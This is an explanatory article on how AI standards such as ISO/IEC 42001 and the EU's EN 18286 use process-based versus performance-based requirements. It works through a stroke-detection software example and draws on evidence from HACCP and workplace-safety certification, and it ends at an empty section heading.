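# Process-based and performance-based requirements in AI standards

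## How process requirements differ from performance requirements

A technical standard is a document in which experts set out agreed rules for a product, service or way of working, in enough detail that someone else can check whether a given case follows them. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it becomes close to compulsory when a customer writes it into a contract or a law gives an advantage to firms that follow it. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover, for example, how a company manages the risks of its systems, looks after its data and measures accuracy.

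A committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 does most of the international work on AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run it jointly, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes it as the focal point for AI within both. ISO says the committee was created in 2017 and lists the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies like this one, which help draft standards through the committees. SC 42's standards include ISO/IEC 42001, which is a management system standard, so it covers an organisation's policies, roles, procedures and reviews.

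Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI standards, in June 2021, and experts join it by applying through their national standards body, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Much of the committee's work supports the EU's AI Act, for which the Commission has requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A European standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. Once the Official Journal of the European Union carries a reference to it, authorities must presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Publishing the standard does not by itself create this presumption, because the Commission reviews each text before submitting the reference. CEN-CENELEC's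 *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the AI Act. It covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that binds the user, "should" marks a recommendation, and "can" marks a possibility. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft quality management standard released for comment in October 2025, defines a requirement as a need or expectation "that is stated and obligatory" and conformity as the fulfilment of a requirement. Under the draft, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) *shall* determine the system's intended purpose but *should consider* consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. A provider that consulted nobody could therefore still conform to the consultation clause.

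Conformity assessment is the demonstration that something fulfils the requirements that apply to it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the final draft of a guide for people who write standards and regulations, lists auditing, testing, inspection and certification as conformity assessment activities. Either the provider or an outside body can do the checking. The guide's examples of what can be assessed include a product, a process, a person, a claim and a management system. A certificate for a company's management system and a test report on its product are therefore evidence about different things, even when both concern the same AI model.

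### The point at which a requirement acts

A requirement can apply to how a company plans, builds or measures an AI system, or to how the finished system behaves.

A *process-based requirement* applies to planning. The organisation must carry out and document an activity, such as a risk assessment, whatever the result. (Scholars of regulation discuss rules of this kind as "management-based regulation".) A *design requirement* applies to construction and requires the product to contain a particular technical feature. A *declaration requirement* applies to measurement. The provider must measure a property by a set method and publish the result, but there is no minimum result. A *performance-based requirement* applies to the result itself. The product must show a stated, testable behaviour, which the provider may achieve by any means. If the behaviour is defined as a fixed value that the product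 must reach, that value is a *pass threshold*.

The word "performance" in a clause or heading does not reliably show whether the requirement concerns process or performance. The draft European standard defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve the intended purpose, but defines performance for a quality management system as a "measurable result", which can concern how an organisation manages its own activities. The draft's chapter on "Performance evaluation" uses the management sense and has sections on review, improvement and the planning of changes. A company could comply with such a chapter without running the model.

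### One concern written five ways

The software some hospitals use to look for signs of stroke on brain scans illustrates the differences. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the marketing of one such program, Viz.AI Contact, and created a new class of device for it. The program analyses computed tomography (CT) images of the brain. When it finds a suspected blockage in a large vessel, it sends a text message to a neurovascular specialist while the first-line clinician is still reading the images in the usual way. The specialist may then become involved sooner than if everyone waited for the radiologist's report.

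Suppose a standards committee worries about one failure, in which a scan shows a blockage and the model doesn't flag it. The table gives five clauses the committee might write. The wording and numbers are invented for illustration.

| Kind of requirement | Clause | What an auditor inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based | The provider shall assess the risk that the model misses a blockage, document the assessment and review it every year. | The risk file, the dates of the reviews, and the staff who did the work, in interviews |
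| Design | The model shall combine two separately trained networks and send an alert when either one detects a blockage. | The architecture, the training records and the installed software |
| Declaration | The provider shall measure, by the method in Annex A, the share of blockages that the model flags, and shall print the figure in the instructions for use. | The test report, its fidelity to Annex A, and the printed figure |
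| Performance-based | In the Annex A test, the model shall flag at least 90% of scans that show a blockage and at most 10% of scans that show none. | The test results, or the model itself on scans that the provider has never seen |
| Provider's own criterion | The provider shall set and justify a minimum share of blockages that the model must flag, and shall show before release that the model reaches it. | The justification, the date on which the provider fixed the number, and the test results |

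Under the process clause, an auditor can fail a company with an excellent model because nobody held the yearly review, and must pass a company with a mediocre model if its records are complete. Under the performance clause, a company conforms if its model meets the required numbers, even if it never wrote a risk assessment.

The declaration clause and the performance clause both depend on "Annex A", which would take most of the technical work. The annex must specify which scans go into the test, how many, from which scanners and patients, and who decides whether a scan shows a blockage. According to the FDA, the company's study of Viz.AI Contact used 300 CT images and compared the program with two trained neuro-radiologists. Different images or experts could have produced a different figure for the same software. The ISO/IEC guide separates requirements for the object from the methods for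 testing it, and the first principle it lists is the separation of types of provision. A committee can thus agree on a measurement method years before it agrees on a threshold, and can write a declaration requirement in the meantime.

### Outputs and outcomes

The five clauses go no further than a system's *outputs*, meaning what it does in a test. None mentions its *outcomes*, the harm or benefit that follows in the world, such as a patient recovering or dying. People care about the software because of its outcomes, but the difference is easy to overlook because a performance requirement sounds as if it were about consequences.

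The 300-image study of Viz.AI Contact tested detection. Clinical evidence then showed that the program could notify a specialist sooner, a result closer to patient outcomes. The FDA's announcement reports no measurement of disability or death. The FDA official Robert Ochs said cautiously that the device "could benefit patients" and that faster treatment "may lessen the extent or progression of a stroke", which is a reasonable inference from what doctors know about stroke.

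A model with the same test scores can have very different consequences at different hospitals. Suppose a model flags 95% of blockages and wrongly flags 10% of scans without one, which passes the performance clause in the table. One hospital uses it on 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show a blockage. The model sends 950 correct alerts and 900 false ones, so slightly more than half of the alerts on the specialist's phone are real. At a second hospital, only 100 of the 10,000 scans show a blockage, so the model sends 95 correct alerts and 990 false ones, or about one real alert in eleven. Specialists there may well start to ignore the alerts, which would reduce the model's benefit even though its test scores had not changed.

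A committee could instead write the outcome into the clause, for example by requiring that patients reach treatment twenty minutes earlier. But treatment times depend on staffing, ambulances and the distance to a surgical centre, none of which the provider controls, and the improvement can only be measured after hospitals have used the product for some time. In practice, performance requirements for AI tend to specify outputs, and someone has to argue separately that better outputs lead to less harm.

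### A test for classifying a clause

If two products could both conform to a clause and still behave very differently in the respect that concerns us, the clause does not work as a performance requirement, whatever its wording. Drafters and auditors can use this test when they are unsure what kind of clause they have.

Suppose stroke model A flags 95 of every 100 blockages and model B flags 60, and neither raises many false alarms. Both providers can conform to the process clause by assessing and documenting the risk of a missed blockage. Both models can satisfy the design clause by containing two networks, even if the networks are weak. Both providers conform to the declaration clause if A's leaflet states 95% and B's states 60%, and a hospital can compare the leaflets to decide which model to buy. Only the performance clause in the table excludes B, because it requires a model to flag at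 least 90% of blockages. A clause that lets providers set their own criterion might not exclude B, since its provider may have written 55% into its plan.

If a clause is not performance-based, its type depends on what would make a company fail it. If a missing record or a skipped activity would do so, the clause is process-based. A missing component points to a design requirement, and a missing or wrongly measured figure points to a declaration requirement.

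The grammatical subject of a requirement does not reliably show which type it is. "The provider shall ensure that the model flags at least 90% of blockages" is a performance requirement even though it is addressed to a company, while "The model shall undergo a yearly safety review" is a process requirement even though its subject is the model.

The test also identifies clauses that are written as performance requirements but have little of their effect. A minimum of 50% would allow both A and B. A minimum for detected blockages with no limit on false alarms would allow a model that flags every scan, which would catch all strokes but be useless for deciding which patient comes first. This is why the clause in the table includes two numbers.

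### Clauses that mix the kinds

Clauses often fall between process and performance requirements. One example is the verification clause in the draft European standard. The provider must test each AI system against the system's specifications, and its test plans must include methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The final text of July 2026 may word this differently. The draft supplies no numbers itself. The provider translates the law into requirements for its system, turns those into specifications, chooses the limits and then runs the test.

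The clause is best read as a process requirement for choosing the limit and a performance requirement for reaching it. It meets the classification test for a process requirement, since Models A and B could both conform with different limits. But a provider that sets a limit of 90% and measures 85% has not met its own acceptance criterion and cannot simply file the result.

How useful the combination is depends on whether an assessor may reject the number. The draft provides some grounds for doing so. It requires system requirements to be complete and unambiguous and test plans to be appropriate to the intended purpose, and it defines validation as verification "where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended purpose". An auditor could argue that a 55% limit is not adequate for software that looks for strokes. The provider could answer that alerting a specialist in 55% of cases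 is better than alerting one in none, since the ordinary reading of scans continues regardless. The clause does not settle this dispute, and two competent auditors could reach different conclusions.

A small change in wording can also turn a process requirement into a performance requirement. The draft's clause on risk requires the provider to establish and maintain a risk management system "aimed at achieving a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider conforms by having a system with that aim. If the clause required the AI system to *achieve* a high level of protection, it would be a performance requirement, though one too vague for a laboratory to test.

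The US rule for stroke-flagging software is a regulation, not a standard, but the same categories of requirement apply, and it mixes nearly all of them. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the definition of the device limits its behaviour: the software does not mark a location on the image or remove cases from the reading queue. These limits look like design requirements, but a tester could check them by watching the software run, and all conforming products treat the queue alike. The maker must describe its algorithms and supply software documentation that includes its own pass/fail criteria. It must also summarise its test results, with their statistical uncertainty, in the labelling, which is a declaration requirement.

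The rule also sets a requirement for results. Testing must demonstrate that the device "will provide effective triage". The rule gives improved time to review as an example but sets no number for it. According to the FDA, later devices of the type reach the market by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. How much two conforming products may differ therefore depends on how much difference the FDA's reviewers will accept between a new device and an old one, which the rule does not specify.

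## Why committees writing AI standards chose process requirements

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286, the quality management standard written for the AI Act, consist almost entirely of process requirements, although the general rules for writing standards favour performance requirements. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, the drafting rules for ISO and IEC committees, a requirement should describe performance wherever possible, so that manufacturers stay free to find new technical solutions. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* has a similar rule. Article 2.8 commits governments to writing technical regulations, which are compulsory, "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics" where appropriate. An annex applies the same rule to bodies that write voluntary standards.

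Both rules contrast performance with design, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. A regulation that sets a fire door's thickness can exclude a foreign door made of a thinner, better material, while one that sets how long the door must resist fire would let it in. A duty to assess and document risk excludes no material or model architecture, so it leaves the technical means as open as a performance requirement does. According to a 2025 teaching text from the Jean Monnet Program, the treaty also allows rules about how a product is made if the method affects the product's characteristics. This only loosely supports AI process standards, since it concerns production methods and not a company's risk reviews.

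The Commission's order for AI Act standards is ambiguous in the same way. Recital 7 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", while Annex II asks for "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based technical specifications of safety and performance requirements". The annex carries more weight because Article 1 of the decision obliges the standards to meet the requirements in Annex II. Recitals only give reasons, and this one reads like a stock description of harmonised standards. The annex also asks for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable", so a committee could write a process standard and still follow its instructions.

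### ISO/IEC 42001 and its template

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. Its seven main clauses have the same titles as those of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, because ISO/IEC's *Annex SL* (2018) prescribes a common structure for management system standards, with "identical subclause titles, identical text and common terms and core definitions". Annex SL is in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives. Part 2 favours performance requirements, but a committee that decides to write a management system standard starts with a large amount of process text from Annex SL.

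Most of the AI-specific content is in the clauses on planning and operation and in the annexes. An organisation must define processes for assessing AI risks, treating them, and assessing how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must carry out all three at planned intervals and keep records. When it treats risks, it compares its chosen controls with the 38 in Annex A, which cover matters such as data, suppliers and the system life cycle. It justifies each control it includes or leaves out in a "statement of applicability", a document that comes from ISO/IEC 27001.

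One of the 38 controls requires the organisation to document how it will verify and validate its AI systems and to specify criteria for doing so. The control sets no criteria itself, so in the stroke example, the provider of model A, which flags 95% of blockages, and the provider of model B, which flags 60%, could both hold a certificate.

### EN 18286

JTC 21 could have offered ISO/IEC 42001 to the Commission as its quality management standard, but the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research body, had advised against relying on it. The JRC's October 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, argued that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. The JRC wanted standards with a "system and product-centric view" and suggested that new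 European standards cite ISO/IEC 42001 only for particular clauses.

The committee wrote a new standard. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that reproduces part of the October 2025 draft, shows how far the text departs from the international template.

| Clause | ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context of the organization | Quality management system |
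| 5 | Leadership | Management responsibility |
| 6 | Planning | Planning |
| 7 | Support | Support |
| 8 | Operation | Product realization |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Operation and control |
| 10 | Improvement | Performance evaluation |

The draft takes many of its definitions from Annex SL, and two of its annexes match its clauses to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. But it also has a long chapter on the product, from design through verification to data management, and another on the period after release, including post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. It defines "quality" unusually, as compliance with all the requirements of the AI Act that apply to providers. An auditor can therefore connect the management system to the legal requirements for the product more easily than with ISO/IEC 42001.

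This connection adds no numerical thresholds, however, because the law sets none. The AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Annex B of the draft covers how a provider selects technical specifications from other harmonised standards, so any thresholds would have to come from those standards or from the provider.

### The state of the European programme

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. The replacement request of June 2025 gave them about ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, and expires on 28 February 2027.

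CEN and CENELEC missed the August date. In October 2025 their technical boards took what *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national members would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the remaining comments in the next version. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

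By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was developing 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The major publications it lists are three technical reports, a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, and EN 18286. The standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, datasets and cybersecurity were still drafts.

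The formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, the first citation of any standard for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists the decision as applicable from 14 October. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin of 2 December, explains that providers who implement the standard gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. Providers are still waiting for standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which fall under Article 15.

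The committees have time to wait. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected partly to the "delayed preparation of standards". According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

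### What the law and the scope left open

Some of the process requirements follow directly from the EU AI Act. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, and a standard for such a system almost has to be process-based. Several other subjects in the Commission's request, such as risk management and data governance, are also activities, so JTC 21 had little choice there. But the law is only part of the explanation, because no legislation required ISO/IEC 42001, and laboratories can test a system's accuracy and robustness.

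The breadth of the standards matters more for these cases, because a threshold only makes sense for a particular task. EN 18286 is not specific to any sector, and the AI Act covers uses from critical infrastructure to hiring. Flagging 90% of blockages may be a reasonable minimum for stroke software, but the figure means nothing for a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission conceded in its request that standards could not always consider each intended purpose, and asked that they at least cover a range of technical options that a provider could assess. JRC likewise concluded, subject by subject, that it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy thresholds, oversight measures or robustness tests for every system. Its experts expected the general standards to contain rules on how a provider chooses metrics and thresholds and shows that they are suitable, rather than fixed numbers.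 Such rules would be much like the fifth clause in the stroke table.

The variety of uses that general standards cover is the best-supported reason they set no thresholds, but it doesn't explain why there are so few narrow standards. The Commission's request expressly permits specifications for particular sectors and uses. The narrower projects on the Luxembourg list are mostly defined by technology instead, with evaluation methods for computer vision in JTC 21 and for language processing in SC 42. A method for evaluating computer vision applies to both stroke scans and factory cameras, so it is also hard to set one minimum score for it.

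### Missing measurements and contested harms

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, attributes the lack of precise technical requirements in many AI standards to the difficulty of checking machine learning systems. Engineers can break conventional software into components and check each against its specification. They cannot do this with most machine learning systems, so they rely on testing, which is a poor guide to how a system will behave in new situations. As a result, according to Pouget and Zuhdi, many standards deal mainly with how a company governs, discloses and supervises its systems. They also cite a case study in which the lack of standardised evaluation metrics was a crucial obstacle to auditing AI.

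The order of publication fits this account. SC 42 had published ISO/IEC 42001 by 2023, but in July 2026 its standard on measuring the performance of classification systems (ISO/IEC 4213) and its series on testing AI (ISO/IEC 42119) were still listed as in development. The Commission's request also supports this account. In it, the Commission tells the committees to reflect the "state of the art", defined as consolidated findings that the field accepts as good practice, not research at an experimental stage, so a committee that follows this definition cannot base a threshold on a metric that specialists still dispute.

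Regulators do set numerical requirements when a task is narrow and there is an agreed way to measure performance. Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of the common specifications that the Commission adopted for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV or SARS-CoV-2. These set out the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, the metrics to record and the thresholds to exceed. Nothing about AI itself prevents a similar document for stroke software. Common specifications come from the Commission rather than a standards committee, so the Commission took responsibility for the numbers.

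Some thresholds in AI standards are political decisions, because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Setting a maximum difference between the scores a hiring tool gives men and women, for example, means deciding how much unequal treatment the law tolerates. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the experts at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set such limits because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority to interpret legislation. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, and European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network, also argued that these decisions should remain within the democratic process.

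Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission set thresholds itself. For instance, it could decide that a consistent 20% disparity between protected groups in job evaluations requires further investigation, and set a much lower threshold for access to medical services. For now, the question is left mainly to prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management.

Committees' reluctance to set numerical requirements is well documented, and the reasons for it are good, but they apply only to some harms. A minimum detection rate for strokes also involves a value judgement, about missed patients and false alarms, yet health regulators routinely make such judgements. Committees' lack of authority over fundamental rights cannot explain why their standards also omit numerical requirements for physical safety.

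### Consensus, templates and deadlines

National standards bodies comment and vote on European drafts, and committees try to reach consensus before that. This could favour process requirements, because a performance threshold excludes some company's product and gives that company a reason to object, whereas any company willing to do the paperwork can meet a requirement to document a risk assessment.

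The evidence that the need for consensus led committees to avoid numerical thresholds is weaker than the reasoning behind the claim. JRC reported that consensus on new work items and their scope had "often proven challenging" and had caused delays. This shows that agreement was slow, but not that members gave up a threshold to reach it. Neither JRC nor Pouget and Zuhdi describe a committee that drafted a numerical threshold and then dropped it in the voting. Committees in other fields also work by consensus and still agree on limits for physical properties such as voltage and current, so consensus probably matters only when the measurements are already in dispute.

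It is also hard to establish how much the certification business influenced the committees. Auditors have checked companies against ISO 9001 for decades, and a new standard with the same structure lets them sell a similar service to AI companies. SC 42 has supported that market with ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. The catalogue entry for EN 18286 carried sponsored listings for the certification companies BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV while the standard's status was still "Not Published".

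This evidence shows that certifiers were ready to sell audits, but not that they shaped the text. A simpler explanation is that Annex SL made management system standards the easiest kind to write, and that companies with ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 certificates could adopt a new one without much reorganisation. This explanation fits ISO/IEC 42001 well, but it fits EN 18286 less well because JTC 21 rejected the ready-made international text and wrote its own.

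Deadlines are a weaker explanation than they appear from the European timetable. The committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 chose process requirements without an AI Act deadline to meet. In Europe, drafts of process standards, such as the one on risk management, ran late, as did drafts on measurable properties such as cybersecurity, so process requirements did not reliably save time. Haste may matter more from now on, because a committee that can skip the formal vote and leave comments for the next version can easily postpone a threshold that needs a year of testing.

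### Who sits on the committees

Critics argue that industry wrote process requirements because it could easily meet them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting "remains heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes.

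The European Commission replied that standardisation is a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". It monitors the work and reviews the finished standards, but it may not interfere in their technical content. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21 and don't draft standards. The campaigners had earlier asked for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission's digital department said it had no documents showing them.

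Even if large companies dominate the committee, it isn't obvious that they would prefer process requirements. These requirements don't keep any product off the market, which suits a company with a mediocre model. Pouget and Zuhdi also warn that vague rules make compliance expensive, and large companies can afford that better than small ones. But a company with an excellent model might welcome a threshold that its competitors fail. Consumer representatives didn't reject the first standard, EN 18286, either. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC, whose experts worked on the standard from the beginning, with pressing for clear requirements, and praises the standard for turning the law into "practical processes which can be verified".

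The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sent the Commission questions about the complaint in September 2025. On 27 November 2026 she asked it to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until the affiliations and minutes are public, outsiders cannot check which members argued for or against a threshold in any particular clause.

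## When a process requirement is the right choice

Process requirements could be right for AI even if large companies did steer the committees towards them. The best-known argument for such requirements predates AI standards. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer asked when a government should make firms plan for safety instead of telling them what to install or what result to reach.

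Their answer depends on cost. If regulators could learn everything for free, any kind of rule would work, since they could write a perfect list of required equipment or a perfect limit for every firm. Real regulators pay for research, monitoring and enforcement, so the choice turns on how expensive it is to measure the results that matter, and on how much firms differ from one another and change over time. In the terms used here, the analysis comes out like this:

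| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Design or performance requirement | Performance requirement |
| Results are expensive to measure | Design requirement | Process requirement |

Each condition rules out one alternative to a process requirement. When results are expensive to measure, an inspector can't tell who has met a performance requirement. A design requirement that suits one factory wastes money in another when firms differ. Variety among firms is an argument only against design requirements, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer a process requirement to a performance requirement, although people often cite it as one.

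Meat processing meets both conditions. US inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria, and some meat has to ship before laboratory results arrive. Plants also make products as different as ground beef and meat-topped pizza. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore required each plant to analyse its own hazards under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The plant finds the points in production where it can control a hazard, monitors each one and corrects any breach of its limits. It sets those limits itself, like the stroke software provider that sets its own minimum detection rate.

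### Applying the conditions to AI

AI systems are in one respect much easier to measure than slaughterhouses or chemical plants, because a tester can run the same software on thousands of cases in an afternoon. Testers can't run a chemical plant repeatedly to measure how often it explodes. For a narrow task with frequent errors, such as finding blockages on scans, most of the cost of testing is collecting the cases and paying experts to label them.

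Rare failures are difficult to measure. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. They need about 300 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, and about three million to rule out one in a million. Measurement is also difficult when experts disagree about the right answer, or when the harm depends on what people do with the output.

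The condition about variety is easier to settle. Companies apply AI to very different tasks and often replace their techniques, which makes most design requirements a poor choice. For example, a clause that requires two separately trained networks could force a provider to keep an architecture it would otherwise drop. AI therefore belongs in the right-hand column of the table, but its row depends on the particular failure. A committee that writes process requirements for everything is treating every failure as expensive to measure.

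Another argument for process requirements is that they still apply when products take on new functions. A duty to identify foreseeable failures and test for them applies equally to a model that sorts images and to one that writes text. A performance requirement often survives a change of technique. For example, a minimum of 90% of blockages flagged still makes sense after the provider of stroke software replaces its network. But that minimum is no longer enough if the software also begins to draft the radiologist's report.

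But a duty general enough to fit every product can be too vague to enforce. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors can't apply vague criteria consistently, while very specific criteria take away the flexibility that made the approach attractive. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents takes a middle course. It lists the situations for which a firm must write operating instructions, such as initial startup and emergency shutdown, but lets the firm decide their content. An AI standard could likewise require a provider of medical AI to assess what happens when a hospital changes its scanners, without prescribing a remedy.

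Firms also know their own systems better than committees do. An AI provider has the training data, the records of failed tests and the complaints from customers. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers may comply more willingly with rules they helped to make. But a firm's knowledge lets it hide hazards, especially those an outsider would not spot. In AI, this knowledge is unevenly spread among firms. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model may know little about how that model was trained, so its risk assessment would draw on less expertise than this argument assumes.

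### Requiring the plan, the action or both

A process requirement can oblige a firm to make a plan, to carry it out, or both. Coglianese and Lazer model the choice from the firm's side. Planning costs *Cp*, and carrying out the plan brings the firm a payoff *M*, which can be negative. The firm knows only the expected payoff, *E(M)*, until it has planned, when it learns *M*. Without any rule, the firm plans if *E(M)* exceeds *Cp* and then carries out the plan if *M* is above zero. The AI examples in the table are invented.

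| Does planning look worthwhile to the firm? | Does acting on the plan pay? | What the rule must require | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Finding crashes that drive away paying customers |
| No | Yes | Planning | Checking whether a smaller, cheaper model handles personal data more safely |
| Yes | No | Action, with a plan that the regulator can inspect | Fixing a known fault that affects few customers |
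| No | No | Planning and action | Finding and correcting unfair rejections by a hiring tool, whose customers are employers |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last row is probably the most common. They also show why a rule that requires action but not planning can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a problem that the regulator would force the firm to fix for $2 million. The expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, so the firm prefers not to plan.

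An AI provider that must correct every bias it documents, but doesn't have to search for bias, has an incentive not to look for it. A process requirement therefore has to cover the search as well as the correction, and someone competent has to judge whether the search was serious.

### What happened in other industries

Early food safety data show how hard that judgement is. The FDA inspected fish processors about once a year, and in about half of the inspections the chosen product line wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most processors still had plans that broke the rule. The USDA had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could generally check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those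 the hazard analysis was incomplete. The sample was under 1% of plants, so the rate elsewhere may have differed.

*Salmonella* in the meat that the USDA sampled nevertheless fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and the combined incidence of seven bacterial infections fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after comparisons don't control for other causes. The performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* that the USDA introduced alongside HACCP are an obvious possible cause, so the figures are better evidence for the combination than for planning alone.

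Massachusetts is a clearer example of a planning rule, because its law on toxic chemicals required firms to write reduction plans but not to follow them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state reported that its firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% from 1990 to 1999. But many other New England states without comparable laws also cut toxic emissions faster than the national average.

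Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, made a more careful comparison, using the fact that only 14 states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals. In a sample of about 31,000 manufacturing plants, those under the rules cut their releases more than other plants and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in the timing and content of states' programmes and also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect releases.

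These studies are relevant to AI standards with legal force because the plants couldn't choose whether the rule applied to them. But states chose whether to adopt a planning law, and those that did may also have been pressing their industries in other ways. Plants in every state also had to report their releases to a public federal inventory, so everyone could see the results. Most AI providers have no equivalent duty to count and publish the harm their systems cause, so the finding only partly applies to them.

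#### Selection and the effect of certification

Voluntary certificates raise a further problem because safer firms may be more likely to apply. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) separated this selection effect from the effect of certification. The study covered OHSAS 18001, a management system standard for workplace safety that was the basis for ISO's current one, ISO 45001. It combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

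The researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked similarly likely to seek certification, then compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups (difference-in-differences). Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Certification itself reduced total injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

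Suppose certified workplaces had four injuries per 100 workers before certification and 3.2 afterwards, a fall of 20%, while uncertified ones stayed at five. A buyer comparing them afterwards would see 36% fewer injuries at the certified workplaces, but more than half of that gap existed before certification. The certificate is useful to the buyer whatever caused the gap. A legislator who wants to make certification compulsory should care only about the 20% fall, which might be smaller among firms that didn't volunteer. Some or all of that fall could also come from a change that coincided with certification, such as a new manager who applied for the certificate and also bought safer machines.

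Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found safety gains among 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. This is encouraging for AI, where one program's output is often another's input.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Injured workers are on the certified firm's own premises and payroll, so the firm notices each injury and pays part of the cost. If a model wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant and the employer may never find out. Workplace injuries are also frequent and clearly defined enough for a statistical agency to count. The result suggests that a management standard can reduce harm that the firm sees and partly pays for, which describes only some AI failures.

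ISO 9001 resembles ISO/IEC 42001 more closely, because the two share a structure. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001 with a matched group that didn't. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters' sales and employment grew faster, while injury rates declined only slightly and total injury costs didn't fall.

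Matching can't rule out that ambition leads companies both to seek certificates and to survive. The outcomes also have little to do with the concerns of AI standards, since a company can grow because customers demand its certificate, whatever the quality of its models. Of these findings, this one is the least useful to a regulator assessing product safety.

Coglianese and Nash (2005) concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies deserve more attention but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection. The later injury study strengthens the case for process standards but does not overturn that judgement.

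### New Zealand's leaking houses

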